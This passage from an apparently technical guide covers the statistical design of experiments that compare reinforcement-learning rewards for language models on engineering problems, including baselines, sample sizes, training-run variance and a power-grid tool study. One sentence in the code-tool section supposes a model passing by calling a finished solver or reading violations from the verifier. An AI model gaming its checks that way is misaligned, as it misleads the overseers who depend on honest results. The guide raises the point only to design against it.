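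The test set should also include changed conditions, such as tighter limits or a missing power line, and combinations of constraints that never appeared together in training. For beams, some training problems could limit stress and deflection and others stress and mass, and the test problems could then limit deflection and mass. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built such tests for programs that simulate a bouncing ball. They trained a model on rotating containers and rotating objects separately, then tested it on problems where both rotate. Their models made solid gains on recombined skills but remained weak on problems that required a new kind of solution.

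### Baselines of equal cost

Sampling several answers from the untrained model and keeping a feasible one is a real alternative to training.

This baseline can be hard to beat. In one of Verma's experiments, reinforcement learning raised first-attempt accuracy by about two percentage points but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts by about three points. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) describes earlier studies with the same pattern, in which the trained model does better than the untrained model with one attempt but worse with many.

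To compare the trained and untrained models fairly, the team has to spread the compute used in training over the problems it expects to solve. If training uses as much compute as generating 400,000 answers, and the team expects to solve 100,000 problems, training adds the compute of four answers to each problem. The untrained model should therefore get five attempts at each problem for the trained model's one.

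If training raises the feasibility rate from 20% to 40% and attempts are independent, the untrained model solves 67% of problems in five attempts and the trained model solves 40% in one. With a larger budget, the trained model does better, solving 95% in six attempts while the untrained model solves 89% in ten. Real failures cluster on hard problems, so the team should measure these rates instead of calculating them.

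It can do so without a separate experiment for each number of attempts. If c of n sampled answers to a problem are feasible, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four feasible answers out of 16, the estimate for four attempts is 73%.

The other baseline is repair, in which the verifier returns the list of violations and the untrained model revises its answer until the compute budget runs out. The budget has to include the longer prompts and every call to the verifier, which may use more compute than the language model if each check is a simulation. The trained models should get the same chance to resample and repair, because the reward that gives the best results on first attempts may not be the best after several.

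### How many test problems

Suppose pass-or-fail training gives a feasibility rate of 35% and graded scores give 41%, the rates on PyGeoX's hard problems. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.35 × 0.65 + 0.41 × 0.59) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 1,020

problems, if each model answers a different random sample. The two products are the variances of a single pass-or-fail result under each reward. With only 100 problems each, the chance of detecting the difference is about 14%.

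Giving both models the same problems reduces the number of problems needed, because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared over 100,000 pairs of models. For many benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models on one question was close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one model, or about half the variance for separate samples. At p = 0.38, the test needs about 510 shared problems instead of 1,020 separate problems for each model. With 100 shared problems, the chance of detecting the gain rises only to about 23%.

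*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test for paired pass-or-fail results. The test uses only the problems that exactly one of the two models solves. Suppose that out of 100 problems, 15 are solved only after graded training and 9 only after pass-or-fail training. If the two rewards were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 31% of the time, so the six-point lead is weak evidence that graded training is better.

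Sampling several answers to each problem also helps. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (Q + A₁/K + A₂/K) ÷ gain²

where Q is the variance due to the choice of problems, A₁ and A₂ are the variances due to randomness in each model's answers, and K is the number of answers per problem. On a mathematics benchmark, Wang found that the choice of questions typically contributed less than half as much standard error as randomness in the answers. If it contributed exactly half, Q would be a fifth of the total variance, and four answers per problem would reduce the requirement from 510 problems to about 205. The total number of answers would rise from 1,020 to 1,640, so this is worthwhile when test problems are scarcer than computing time.

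These calculations assume that the problems are independent. This is often false in engineering, where many problems may be variations on one template. If problems come in groups of m and results within a group have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 50 templates, 20 problems from each and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 problems are equivalent to only about 345 independent ones. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports factors from 2.4 to 12.4 with 13 repetitions of each task, so the original sample-size calculation no longer applied and the study's power depended on the number of tasks, which was 36.

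The right error bar also depends on which accuracy is being estimated. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, which summarises the US standards agency's guidance on evaluation statistics, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A practitioner who will use the model on new designs needs the second, so the error bar calculation has to include Q.

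Comparing six rewards also creates more chances of a false positive. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies Holm's correction, which starts by dividing the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. If a practitioner compares five rewards with pass-or-fail, the strictest threshold is 1%, and they need about 760 shared problems for 80% power instead of 510. Naming one main comparison in advance, such as graded against pass-or-fail, keeps the requirement for that comparison at about 510.

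### How many training runs

A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of one trained model's score, but a second training run with the same reward could produce a better or worse model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated one supervised fine-tuning run with three random seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured.

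Verma gives the number of runs needed for each reward as

runs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2s² ÷ gain²

where s is the standard deviation between runs. In Verma's experiments, s was about 5 percentage points, which means 11 runs per reward to detect a gain of 6 points and 99 to detect a gain of 2. Other setups are steadier. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three reinforcement learning runs of a 35-billion-parameter agent had success rates of 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%, a standard deviation of 1.0.

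Practitioners therefore have to measure s in their own setup, and three runs are too few to measure it well. If the runs follow a normal distribution, an estimate of 1.0 from three runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.5 to 6.3.

Test problems and training runs can partly substitute for each other. With R runs per reward, n shared problems and one answer per problem from each run, the variance of the measured gain is approximately

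2s²/R + Q/n + (A₁ + A₂)/(nR)

where s now excludes randomness in the answers. The table uses the variances from the previous example to estimate how many runs each reward needs for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 6 points.

| Standard deviation between runs | 100 problems | 200 problems | 510 problems | 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Not achievable | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 points | Not achievable | 13 | 6 | 5 |
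| 5 points | Not achievable | 27 | 15 | 13 |

With 100 problems, the choice of problems alone creates too much uncertainty for more training runs to overcome. Beyond about 500 problems, adding runs helps more than adding problems. The smallest entries are too low because the formula assumes that s is known. With few runs, Welch's t-test on the runs' average scores accounts for the uncertainty in s and requires somewhat more runs.

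Using the same seed for every reward, as Cabral and colleagues did, does not cancel out the effect of chance, because different rewards produce different updates and the models then sample different answers.

Training with each of six rewards six times would take 36 runs. A team that can do only 12 would learn more about its main comparison by testing two rewards six times each than by testing all six twice each.

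### Applying the test to the power grid

There are two main explanations for the low balance rates that Bernier and colleagues found. The reward may carry too little information for GRPO to learn from, or the model may be unable to do the calculation.

If the reward is the obstacle, grading the size of each imbalance should greatly increase the share of balance equations satisfied without any tool, including on grids with a missing component. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) suggests that such an effect is possible. In that paper, a more detailed reward raised the rate of a target behaviour from about 0.5% to nearly 50%, while training with a sparse reward failed.

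If calculation is the obstacle, the graded reward may still shrink the imbalances at first, as the model learns a better typical solution, but they should stop shrinking before they reach the tolerance. Researchers can detect this with a control that submits the average solution from the training set as the answer to every test problem. A trained model that balances no more buses than this fixed answer has not learned to respond to the loads.

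The practitioner can test the model's ability to calculate directly before training. The model gets the voltages from a solved problem and computes the power flowing out of one bus, first on a two-bus grid and then on larger ones. If it can't do this within the tolerance, it can't reliably check its own answers. A second test is to have the model attempt each problem several times. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that models that solved more problems in several attempts before reinforcement learning generally solved more afterwards.

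However, a model can learn a task that it consistently failed before training. Sun and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles written in an unfamiliar programming language. Before training, the model had failed to solve them in 128 attempts per problem. A pass-or-fail reward alone produced no progress. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed helped at first, but the model still solved fewer than 0.01% of the puzzles. After they switched to a pass-or-fail reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose to nearly 100%.

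A practitioner who stopped after 400 steps would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the ability. The power grid comparison should include a version that starts with graded scores and later switches to pass-or-fail, with enough steps after the switch to avoid this mistake. Easier problems may also help. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) found that every method tested failed on problems that the model never solved, but that mixing in easier problems worked. For the power grid, the easier problems could use smaller grids.

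### Adding a code tool

The clearest test is to train four versions of the model, using the original fraction and the graded reward each with and without a Python tool. The tool should do arithmetic but exclude power-flow packages and the verifier. Otherwise the model could pass by calling a finished solver or by reading its violations from the verifier, and the experiment would no longer test calculation alone.

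Before training, the practitioner should also test the model with the tool. If the balance rate rises immediately, the model already knew the equations and needed help only with the arithmetic. After training, the four versions could give any of these results:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The graded reward works without the tool, and the fraction does not | The reward carried too little information |
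| Neither reward works without the tool, and both work with it | The model could not do the calculation |
| Only the graded reward with the tool works | Both were obstacles |
| Nothing works, even with the tool | The model doesn't know the method, or the training setup is faulty |

In the last case, adding a power-flow solver would help distinguish the two possibilities. If the model succeeds with the solver, it can read the grid data but lacked the solution method. If it still fails, the practitioner should check the input format, the tolerance and the training code.

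The model in the PyGeoX experiment could also run code, so the benefit of detailed rewards there may not carry over to a model that has to do the arithmetic itself.

The feasibility rate may be zero in several of the four versions, so the practitioner should also report the balance rate and the median imbalance. If none of 1,000 answers is feasible, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. About 150 problems would be enough to detect an increase from 0% to 5%. Testing whether the tool changes the effect of the reward means comparing two differences, which takes about twice as many problems per version as comparing two models.

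The 14 balance checks in one answer are correlated, because one wrong voltage affects the checks at every neighbouring bus. Treating 1,000 answers as 14,000 separate checks could make the standard error up to 3.7 times too small, so the calculation should use each answer's average instead. Test problems that only vary the loads on one grid show how the model performs on that grid. A claim about power grids in general would need tests on many different grids.
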